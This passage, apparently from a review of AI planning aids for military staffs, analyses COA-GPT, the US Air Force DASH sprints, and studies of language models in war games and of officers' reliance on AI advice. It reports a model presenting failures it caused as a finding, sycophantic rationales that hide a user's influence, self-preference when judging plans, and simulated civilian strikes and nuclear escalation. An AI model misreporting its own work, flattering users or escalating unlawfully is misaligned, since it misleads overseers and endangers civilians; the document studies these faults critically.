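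The paper on COA-GPT compared its plans with published results from systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, and with one human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The strongest trained system had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the scenario, whereas COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds without that training. Even with text input and no human feedback, COA-GPT's average score was higher than that of every trained system. The best version, which used human feedback, scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert.

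COA-GPT did less well on casualties, losing more friendly units on average than the other methods. The human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest the difference may be because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the human and the trained systems could adjust throughout the battle.

The scoring rule helps explain how a side could lose more units and still score higher. A side gains 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge and for each unit lost. COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units as the trained systems and lost more of its own, so its higher score must have come from the bridges. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed earns a net 10 points, while a unit that stays safely on the near bank earns none.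 Taking the objective, which is the purpose of the mission, earns no points in itself.

Gallitelli objects that the score gives a friendly loss the same absolute value as an enemy loss and leaves out what Clausewitz called friction, the accidents and delays that spoil plans. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, similarly warns that systems built to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat old mistakes about attrition.

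The feedback results also need careful interpretation. The researchers wrote two instructions in advance and gave them to the model for every plan. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy aircraft. The second was to leave one bridge to the scouts and send the remaining ground units in two groups against the enemy artillery. Scores rose and varied less with these instructions. But the second instruction is most of a plan in itself, so the improvement shows that the model could follow good advice from someone who knew the scenario.

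### What later designs changed

Goecks and Waytowich themselves called for an enemy that does more than hold positions and fly patrols. In *IFPV* (2026), language models generate plans and a separate simulation tests them against an enemy that responds in real time. The simulation includes weapon range, suppression and randomness in whether shots hit. The responsive enemy removes one of the most generous assumptions in both older designs, though its behavior still depends on how its designers modeled it.

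*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes dividing the work among several models, in stages that follow military doctrine. The paper comes from South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University. In this design, a language model extracts the tasks and purpose from the higher headquarters' order. Other models assess the terrain and enemy, generate courses of action and test them in a war game against the enemy's most likely course of action. The system then recommends a course of action based on probability of success, expected damage and reliability.

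This system treats the enemy more realistically than COA-GPT does, because it isn't given every enemy position at the start. It begins with a template of how the enemy deploys according to its own doctrine, fits the template to the terrain and adds the units that sensors have found. A generative model then estimates where the rest are. If doctrine puts artillery behind high ground, for instance, the model looks for a suitable hill. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, so the operator can tell them apart at a glance. That helps only if the war game also treats the dashed units as uncertain. The estimated positions will be wrong if the enemy has stopped following its doctrine or knows that its opponent is relying on it.

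Testing plans against the most likely enemy action adds another assumption. A plan can do well against that action but fail against a less likely, more dangerous one. Park and colleagues rate possible enemy actions for threat as well as likelihood, so a staff could ask for the war game to be repeated against the most threatening one.

They also write that current AI can generate all possible options, given good data on routes and on enemy and friendly forces. The Swedish figures make that hard to believe, because even ten platoons can be placed in 14 boxes in millions of ways. Park and colleagues have so far published a design without experiments and leave validation to future work.

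### What the written rationale is

In Schubert and colleagues' design, the score is the actual reason the plan was selected. It may be a poor reason, but an operator who knows the formula can dispute it. A language model's rationale, however, is more generated text, and there is no guarantee that it matches the process that produced the plan.

COA-GPT's template begins with an overview that explains why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, followed by the orders to each unit. Because a language model generates text in sequence, it argues that the plan is feasible before it has written the orders. The plan is simulated only after the commander approves it, so no calculation supports the case for feasibility that the commander reads.

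Some of the claims have no basis. The template defines a feasible plan as one that fits the available time, space and resources, but the mission text in the test gives no deadline and the list of units doesn't include fuel or ammunition. The template also asks how the plan differs from the others, but the researchers requested only one plan at a time. "Suitable" means only that the plan can accomplish the objective, and leaves out the legal and ethical test in the US Army's guide. The guide's fifth criterion, completeness, is reduced to a rule that every unit must have an order. A model will usually fill in whatever a template asks for, so an operator could read four reassuring words that don't reflect any check.

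Newer models often work through a problem in writing before they answer. This tends to improve the answer and gives the operator more to inspect. But the written reasoning is also generated text, and it can leave out something that influenced the answer.

The user's own opinion is one such influence, since language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Suppose a commander mentions a preference for the northern bridge, and the aid recommends it because the road is wide and the enemy there is weak. Both reasons may be true, but if the aid would have chosen the southern bridge without the remark, then the remark determined the recommendation and the rationale omits it. A staff can test for this by making the same request several times with the remark and several times without it, since answers also vary from run to run.

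Goecks and Waytowich counted it as a strength that COA-GPT followed the commander's wishes. But both of the standard instructions they gave it were sensible, so the experiment didn't test whether it would warn against a foolish one. When an aid agrees with a commander, it may only be repeating the commander's own view rather than giving an independent opinion.

More capable models can still misreport the cause of their own results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. A planning aid could similarly give a simulated convoy too little fuel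 and then report that the route is impassable. The staff would discard a good route and look for a fault in the road instead of the simulation.

### When an aid ranks its own plans

An aid may also have to compare its own plan with one the staff drew up. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round of Epoch AI's tests, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The staff's plan may therefore be better, but the aid may still prefer its own, because language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges.

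Even a small bias of this kind can change the ranking. Suppose the staff's plan deserves 65 points and the aid's plan 60, but the aid adds 8 points to its own work. It will rank its own plan first, by 68 to 65. Averaging repeated rankings won't help, because the aid adds the extra points every time.

Some of the preference may be deserved, since a strong model's answer is often better. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the bias remained after researchers accounted for differences in quality. Those studies also found that models favour the judgements of other models in the same family, so a second model from the same developer is a weak check on the first.

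Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, found that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judgement suffers more when they are wrong. A capable aid may therefore be least reliable as a judge when its own plan is the bad one. Feng also found that disguising who wrote a text can reduce the bias, though not every method works. A staff could put the competing plans into the same format and wording before asking the aid to rank them, or have people rank them instead.

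A simulator's scores can be biased towards the aid's plan even though wording doesn't affect them, because the search has fitted that plan to the simulator's rules. If the staff's plan depends on a marsh to slow the enemy and the simulator ignores terrain, the staff's score will leave out the marsh's effect, and the aid's plan will probably score higher.

### Where to look for the assumptions

The table lists the main ways an assumption can enter a plan, the signs it leaves and how an operator could find it.

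| Source of the assumption | How it shows in the plan | How an operator could see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data age** | The plan attacks a position the enemy may have left, or uses a bridge that was open yesterday. | Display the time of the latest report beside each enemy unit and route. |
| **Terrain** | Units move at the same speed everywhere, and all crossings look equally good. | Compare the travel times for a good road and a bad one of the same length. |
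| **Enemy model** | The enemy holds its position or keeps to its route whatever happens. | Replay the simulation past first contact, then move one estimated enemy unit and run it again. |
| **Objective and weights** | The plan scores well but lets enemy units through, spends friendly units freely or neglects the objective. | Show losses, breakthroughs and mission success separately, then change a weight and see whether the ranking changes. |
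| **Doctrine in the prompt** | The plan omits a task that the unit's manual requires, or uses "suitable" in a narrower sense. | Read the prompt and compare its definitions with the manual in force. |
| **Available orders** | The plan has no timings, reserve or withdrawal. | Ask for the full list of orders the aid can give. |
| **The user's wording** | The plan matches a preference the commander mentioned but gives other reasons for it. | Repeat the request without the remark. |

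## Trials that score AI-generated plans

Finding out how often AI-generated plans are bad requires scoring a large number of them. The US Air Force began doing so in April 2025 with a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Developers build planning tools on site, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, solve simulated combat problems with and without the tools.

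The plans in these trials are much smaller than an Army division's. Some amount to a choice of aircraft and weapon for a target, so a good score is evidence only of how well the AI handles decisions of that size.

### The sprints

In the first DASH sprint, four companies and a military coding team wrote software to work out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield. US and Canadian battle managers ran one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with human ones. If that means the same error rate, the software also produced three times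 as many invalid solutions. The battle managers used the software second, so practice probably explains some, but hardly all, of the gain in speed.

In the second sprint, in July 2025, six companies and a military team worked on choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

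The 6,000 solutions average about 300 per problem, and a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours. In practice, other software has to select which ones a person sees, and if it selects by score, the optimizer's curse applies again.

In one case from the second sprint, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. This implies that one fault caused at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. An operator who doesn't know about the fault may see the same mistake in many options and think it is correct because they agree.

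Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the sprints, gave reporters a more cautious account. The software generated ten COAs in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's COAs weren't completely viable. The 30-fold figure presumably counts options over a whole session, since ten COAs is only about three times the staff's total. The errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time for checks and balances. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

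One response is to limit AI to narrow tasks. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours this because operators then have a fair idea of what the answer should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This should help, but a person still had to account for the clouds even when the task was matching a weapon to a target, which is about as narrow as planning gets.

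In the third sprint, in September 2025, the tools had to produce a whole sequence of actions, including support such as refuelling and jamming. Seven teams of developers worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. This sprint produced the best-known figures of the series. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that raters judged 97 per cent of the best tool's COAs viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those produced by humans. The tools needed less than a minute, while humans typically took about 19 minutes.

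### What the 97 per cent means

This comparison sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for the humans as a group, and part of the gap comes from selecting the best of seven tools. Suppose all seven teams had built equally good tools, with 85 per cent of plans viable, and the raters scored 30 plans from each. The highest-scoring tool would then get about 93 per cent on average, through luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole 49-point gap, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score somewhat below 97 per cent next time.

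A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Henley's article gives neither comparison. It also does not report how many plans the raters scored, what instructions they received, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

The human planners also worked at a disadvantage, as Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, explained in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most had trained for air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved other domains, such as sea, space and cyberspace. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them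 under pressure. In the first two sprints, the machines were only as accurate as humans, and their big advantage appeared in the sprint designed to overload people.

The comparison still has some value, because commanders would most want help when problems are unfamiliar and staffs are tired, as happens in war. The people and the tools also received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents. Unlike the best tools, people forgot or misremembered details when time ran short.

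But the developers of the 97 per cent tool had prepared the briefing for it by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the narrative passages. The "under a minute" figure excludes that work. A headquarters that bought the tool would need to know who will prepare the data when the orders and weapons data change overnight, and how the tool performs if nobody does. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

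The scores also measure only whether a plan was viable, not whether it would have done better than the alternatives. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers added some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. The general had cited cloud as an example of what made plans fail in the previous sprint. The 97 per cent figure therefore comes from a setting that only lightly tested a known weakness.

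Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A plan can be rated viable and still need work, so an operator can often repair it instead of accepting it as is or rejecting it.

When the machine's plan can't be repaired and the only alternative is one made by hand, the two figures show how strong a reason for rejection has to be. If both figures hold, the machine's plan starts with odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, of being viable, while the handmade plan's odds are 48 to 52, or about 0.92 to 1. Rejecting the machine's plan improves the chance of getting a viable one only if a warning sign cuts its odds by a factor of at least 35, so the sign must be at least 35 times as common in bad plans as in good ones. For a tool with 70 per cent viability, a factor of 2.5 is enough. A vague feeling that the plan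 is odd won't often meet the stricter standard, but the use of an infrared weapon under thick cloud does.

For the same reason, it would help to know how often operators accepted a non-viable plan and whether they trusted the best tool more than the worst. Henley writes that their trust grew over the third sprint, but doesn't report either of these.

### From single steps to whole plans

In the Air Force's model of battle management, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If software got each step right 97 per cent of the time, its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67 per cent of plans (0.97¹³) would be correct at every step.

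In May 2026, the Air Force combined three of the steps in a larger experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Tools from different developers worked in sequence: one recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third built a COA around that pairing of target and means. Airmen and Space Force personnel looked for flaws in the tools' logic while the developers sat directly behind them. One captain said that his team had initially needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, but a week later could complete five or six in that time with the software. This is one crew's account after a week of practice, and Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* gives no accompanying viability score. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing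 and that early trends showed faster decisions.

Another sprint followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Its scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during play and problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but they are harder to score because competent raters can disagree about which plans are viable. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that compared runs with and without the tools in real time, but gives no results.

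Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is meant for planning at large headquarters. Its contractors, including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, are building software to draft operation plans and war-game courses of action automatically (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe are the first intended users.

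An advertisement for Scale AI's e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises a 36 per cent cut in planning time and refers to results from Thunderforge. It doesn't state what the company timed or against what baseline, so operators should treat the number as a vendor's claim unless an official evaluation supports it. A cut of that size is possible. If drafting takes up 36 per cent of a staff's planning time, software that drafted instantly would save that much. The advertisement gives no comparable figure for the quality of the plans.

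### Choices in simulated conflict

Other researchers have examined which actions language models choose when several would work. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented nations and found that most escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews both studies.

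Drinkall adapted Rivera's method to the law of war. In each simulation, one model played six anonymous nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each of three models played 30 simulations, 10 in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The table gives Drinkall's results, except for the fourth column, which is calculated from the second and third.

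| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Civilian strikes per simulation that had any | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 5.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | about 4.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

A high average score can hide a few choices that no commander could accept. Each simulation allows up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), so LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4 per cent of the possible total. A model that picked actions at random would have made about 42. LLaMA would therefore look nearly faultless if scored action by action, but two-thirds of its simulations included at least one attack on a purely civilian target, which breaks the legal rule that forces must distinguish civilians from combatants.

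The fourth column shows that such strikes appear to come in clusters. The models differed in how often they struck a civilian target at all, but for every model, simulations with at least one civilian strike had about five on average. The expected harm also grew over time. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike a casualty value based on historical incidents, and the average value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Operators may therefore need to review an aid's proposals more closely as a crisis continues, even if it behaved well at the start.

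The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, though two of the models hit dual-use targets more often outside the South China Sea. Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may itself encourage aggression, that the casualty values are rough, and that there was no human comparison group. The three models are also well behind current ones. The results are better evidence that models differ, and that buyers should test for those differences, than of how often a current aid would propose an unlawful strike.

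Testing whether a model knows the rules is easier. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations to measure accuracy and refusals. Drinkall argues for simulation on the grounds that a model can refuse an openly illegal order and still drift into unlawful or doubtful choices over many turns.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of games, both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts and demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

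GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Each model's percentages come from only 14 appearances. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The effect is still worth checking for in a planning aid, because military requests nearly always come with a deadline.

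Payne also found that in more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Viability scores don't reveal this pattern because raters score only the plans they receive. An aid that never proposes withdrawal could give a losing commander five viable COAs and omit the one that would save the force.

Written caution didn't reliably lead to cautious choices, either. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. When a proposal includes a paragraph on risk, the operator should check whether anything in the plan changed because of it.

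### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI tested single recommendations instead of whole games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half on escalation. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising, added sentences to some versions, and put every question to eight models five times, with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers.

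On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff that asks only once would not see this variation, and one that asks several times could still miss it. If an aid proposes a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, the chance that it proposes none in five runs is about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

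A model that answers consistently may still recommend extreme actions. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ and a good adviser would take that into account. The study had no correct answers or human responses for comparison, so it can't show that models advise worse than officers do. But its results show that a test of a model's advice to one country is weak evidence about its advice to another.

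In a smaller check, the researchers added a "none of the above" option and let the models write their own recommendation. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing cooperation with conditions, which wasn't on the original list. A planning aid that must choose from a fixed list of orders may likewise be presenting its second choice, with no sign of this on the screen.

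Nobody has yet explained where the escalation comes from. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and treat the cause as an open question. The training data, the list of actions and the wording of the scenario are all possible causes. The answer affects what a buyer can do, since a staff can reword the scenario or change the list of actions but can't retrain the model.

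Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no war game that relies on language models should inform planning without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for that use. Matlin doesn't think ordinary benchmarks can provide one. In a human war game, the staff knows which officer decided each clash and can ask why. When language models run the game, generated text can determine both what the enemy attempts and whether it succeeds, so one may not provide a check on errors in the other. This is a reason to require a safety case for such games, even though human war games have none and divisions short of time often skip the war game altogether.

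Matlin would instead use such games to stress-test the AI advisers. Before deploying its own adviser, a headquarters could run the same crisis many times, with and without a deadline and from winning and losing positions, and record which options it never proposes.

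## Experiments and surveys with military personnel

The Air Force sprints measured the quality of the tools' plans, but their published results don't include how often operators accepted a bad one. Researchers have measured reliance more directly with simpler advice, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or whether to approve a strike. Their results seem to conflict. American cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less often than civilians did. Israeli personnel were more reluctant to act on a machine's recommendation than on a human's, and an AI's labels had no detectable effect on Australian trainee officers. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things as mistakes.

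### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The American experiment takes its design from Horowitz and Kahn (2023). Their paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants see a picture of an aircraft and decide whether it belongs to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they play ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features hidden. After they answer, an adviser gives an opinion, and they can keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they get no advice and their first answer stands.

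The experiment randomly varies whether the adviser is an AI or a human analyst, and whether participants read that it has "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it is still in testing. It also randomly varies whether the advice is right or wrong, regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn's best-known finding is that participants who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for those with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those with modest scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

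These findings don't establish that a short AI course makes officers gullible. The researchers didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with modest scores may differ from the rest in other ways. The switches also include changes to both right and wrong answers. A unit that runs such a course could check for this effect by testing officers with planted errors before and after it.

Across the nine countries, people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got none right. Participants therefore seem to have weighed the advice against their confidence in their own ability. The description of the AI's testing had little influence on people with below-average trust in AI, so a staff that distrusts AI may pay little attention to good evidence about where a planning aid performs well.

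### How often cadets followed wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. It compares them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The error rates come only from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (one person's decision in one round), and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

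The paper also gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent for the same error. These come from a regression on 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. The lower rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are the errors divided by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only the trials with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates, to 7.8 and 18.0 per cent. Adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI accounts for the small remaining difference.

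Even the higher figures understate how often people gave way when the AI contradicted them. If a participant's first answer was already wrong, wrong advice agreed with it, so the participant had no need to switch. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, which is little better than guessing. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, then when the advice was wrong, it contradicted about 77 per cent of the cadets' first answers but only about 52 per cent of the public's.

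| Errors as a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (estimate) | about 11% | about 35% |

On the last measure, the cadets' advantage grows from about twofold to threefold. The estimate is rough because the test was harder than the practice rounds, but it shows that the published comparison probably understates the cadets' advantage over the public.

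These rates exclude trials in which the AI and the participant independently made the same mistake. On the same assumption, cadets ended up with the AI's wrong answer in about 31 per cent of wrong-advice trials (8 per cent by switching and 23 per cent because they were already wrong), compared with about 66 per cent for the public. In most of these trials, the participant was already wrong and the AI's advice did not correct the mistake. A staff that misjudges a river crossing and then receives an AI plan with the same misjudgement will probably become more certain of it.

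### Why the aversion figure is too high

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. The way they counted doesn't support their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias, or their conclusion that the cadets' training hadn't reduced it.

The study defines following the AI's advice as changing an answer to match it, and counts every failure to follow correct advice as aversion. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer. The trial counts as aversion because the cadet didn't switch, even though the cadet didn't reject the advice.

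The paper describes a filter that kept only advice that contradicted the first answer. This would solve the problem, but it would also have removed a large share of the trials, and the number analysed is close to the total expected without a filter. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 easier trials should have included AI advice. The paper analyses 516. For the public, the expected number is 1,560 and the number analysed is 1,592.

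The number of aversion cases supports the same conclusion. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. All of these could be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89 per cent of the trials with right advice, but they got 77 per cent right during practice. At that accuracy, right advice would have contradicted them only about 59 times. Real aversion would then be at most 11 per cent of all their trials, and for the public at most 24 per cent.

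The counting rule also explains why the two groups' scores are so similar. When half the advice is right and people seldom switch, any group will score a little under 50 per cent. The study therefore does not show whether cadets reject good advice more or less often than civilians, and 44 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of good plans officers would turn down. The automation bias figures don't have this problem, because they count only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one.

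If exactly half the advice was right, the same counts imply that cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times, while the public switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. Listening to the AI would then have slightly improved the cadets' accuracy and made the public's worse. This is weak evidence that the cadets could tell good advice from bad, because a small departure from an even split would change their result considerably.

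### Whether training explains the cadets' result

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because West Point teaches them about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. This is plausible, but the two groups differ in several other ways.

One possible explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public is skill. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept a well-tested aid's advice, so some of the public's switches may have been sensible decisions that turned out badly. After the regression adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still only about 0.4 times the public's (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.2 to 0.8). But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and the cadets' result is based on only 20 errors.

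The samples were also taken three years apart, the public's in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task hasn't changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI probably hasn't changed much, but they accept that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI knowledge and experience. Many young people, with or without military training, could have learned to check a machine's answer from three years of using chatbots that make visible mistakes. Most of the public participants, who came from nine countries, weren't American, and 43 per cent were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. A sample of American students from 2025 would have been a much better comparison.

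Cadets responded to what they read about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates barely differed between the two descriptions, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the ratio between the rates is more informative than their levels.

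In the experiment, advice from the adviser described as well tested was just as likely to be wrong, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing and not to the quality of the advice. Their response would be sensible in a headquarters where such descriptions are true, but it would also lead them to rely more on an aid whose maker exaggerates its testing. An operator would need to ask who did the tests and under which conditions.

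### Approving a strike

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross studied a decision with much higher stakes. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in full in *AI for Military Support*.

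Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI aid. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to approve whatever the machine suggests. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have assumed this bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

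This is the largest and most realistic of the experiments on military personnel, with 2,015 participants from an army that has used such aids in war. But a decision to approve a strike can't be marked right or wrong in the way that an identification of an aircraft can. A preference for human sources counts as algorithm aversion only if the machine's advice is at least as good as theirs. If an aid misidentifies 10 per cent of targets and human analysts misidentify 5 per cent, an officer shows good judgement by being stricter with the aid when many civilians are at risk.

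A finding of no automation bias is similarly hard to interpret. Comparing a human source with a machine source can show that people favour one of them, but not that they approve too many strikes recommended by both. If participants approved 70 per cent of unjustified strikes whichever source recommended them, the comparison would show no difference, even though participants would usually approve an unjustified strike that the machine recommended.

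According to the abstract, more detailed information about the target reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that it eliminated the gap between the sources. His summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it's hard to know how much the detail would matter to a commander. Closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement. The detail helped if participants approved more of the aid's good recommendations, but it may have done harm if they also approved more of the bad ones.

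Officers' aversion to individual AI recommendations also gives little protection if the AI makes many of them. In Shereshevsky's example, a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 80 per cent of the human process's targets and only 40 per cent of the AI's, they would approve about 7,300 strikes a year instead of 80. He considers this growth in lawful destruction a more serious danger than automation bias, though he bases this on legal theory, not an experiment.

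### Labels that made no detectable difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each participant acted as the gunner of a remote weapon that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared, and could click the mouse to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

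The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. In some clips, labelled boxes appeared around objects, like those drawn by object-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes false. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often participants made the right decision with true labels, false labels or no labels.

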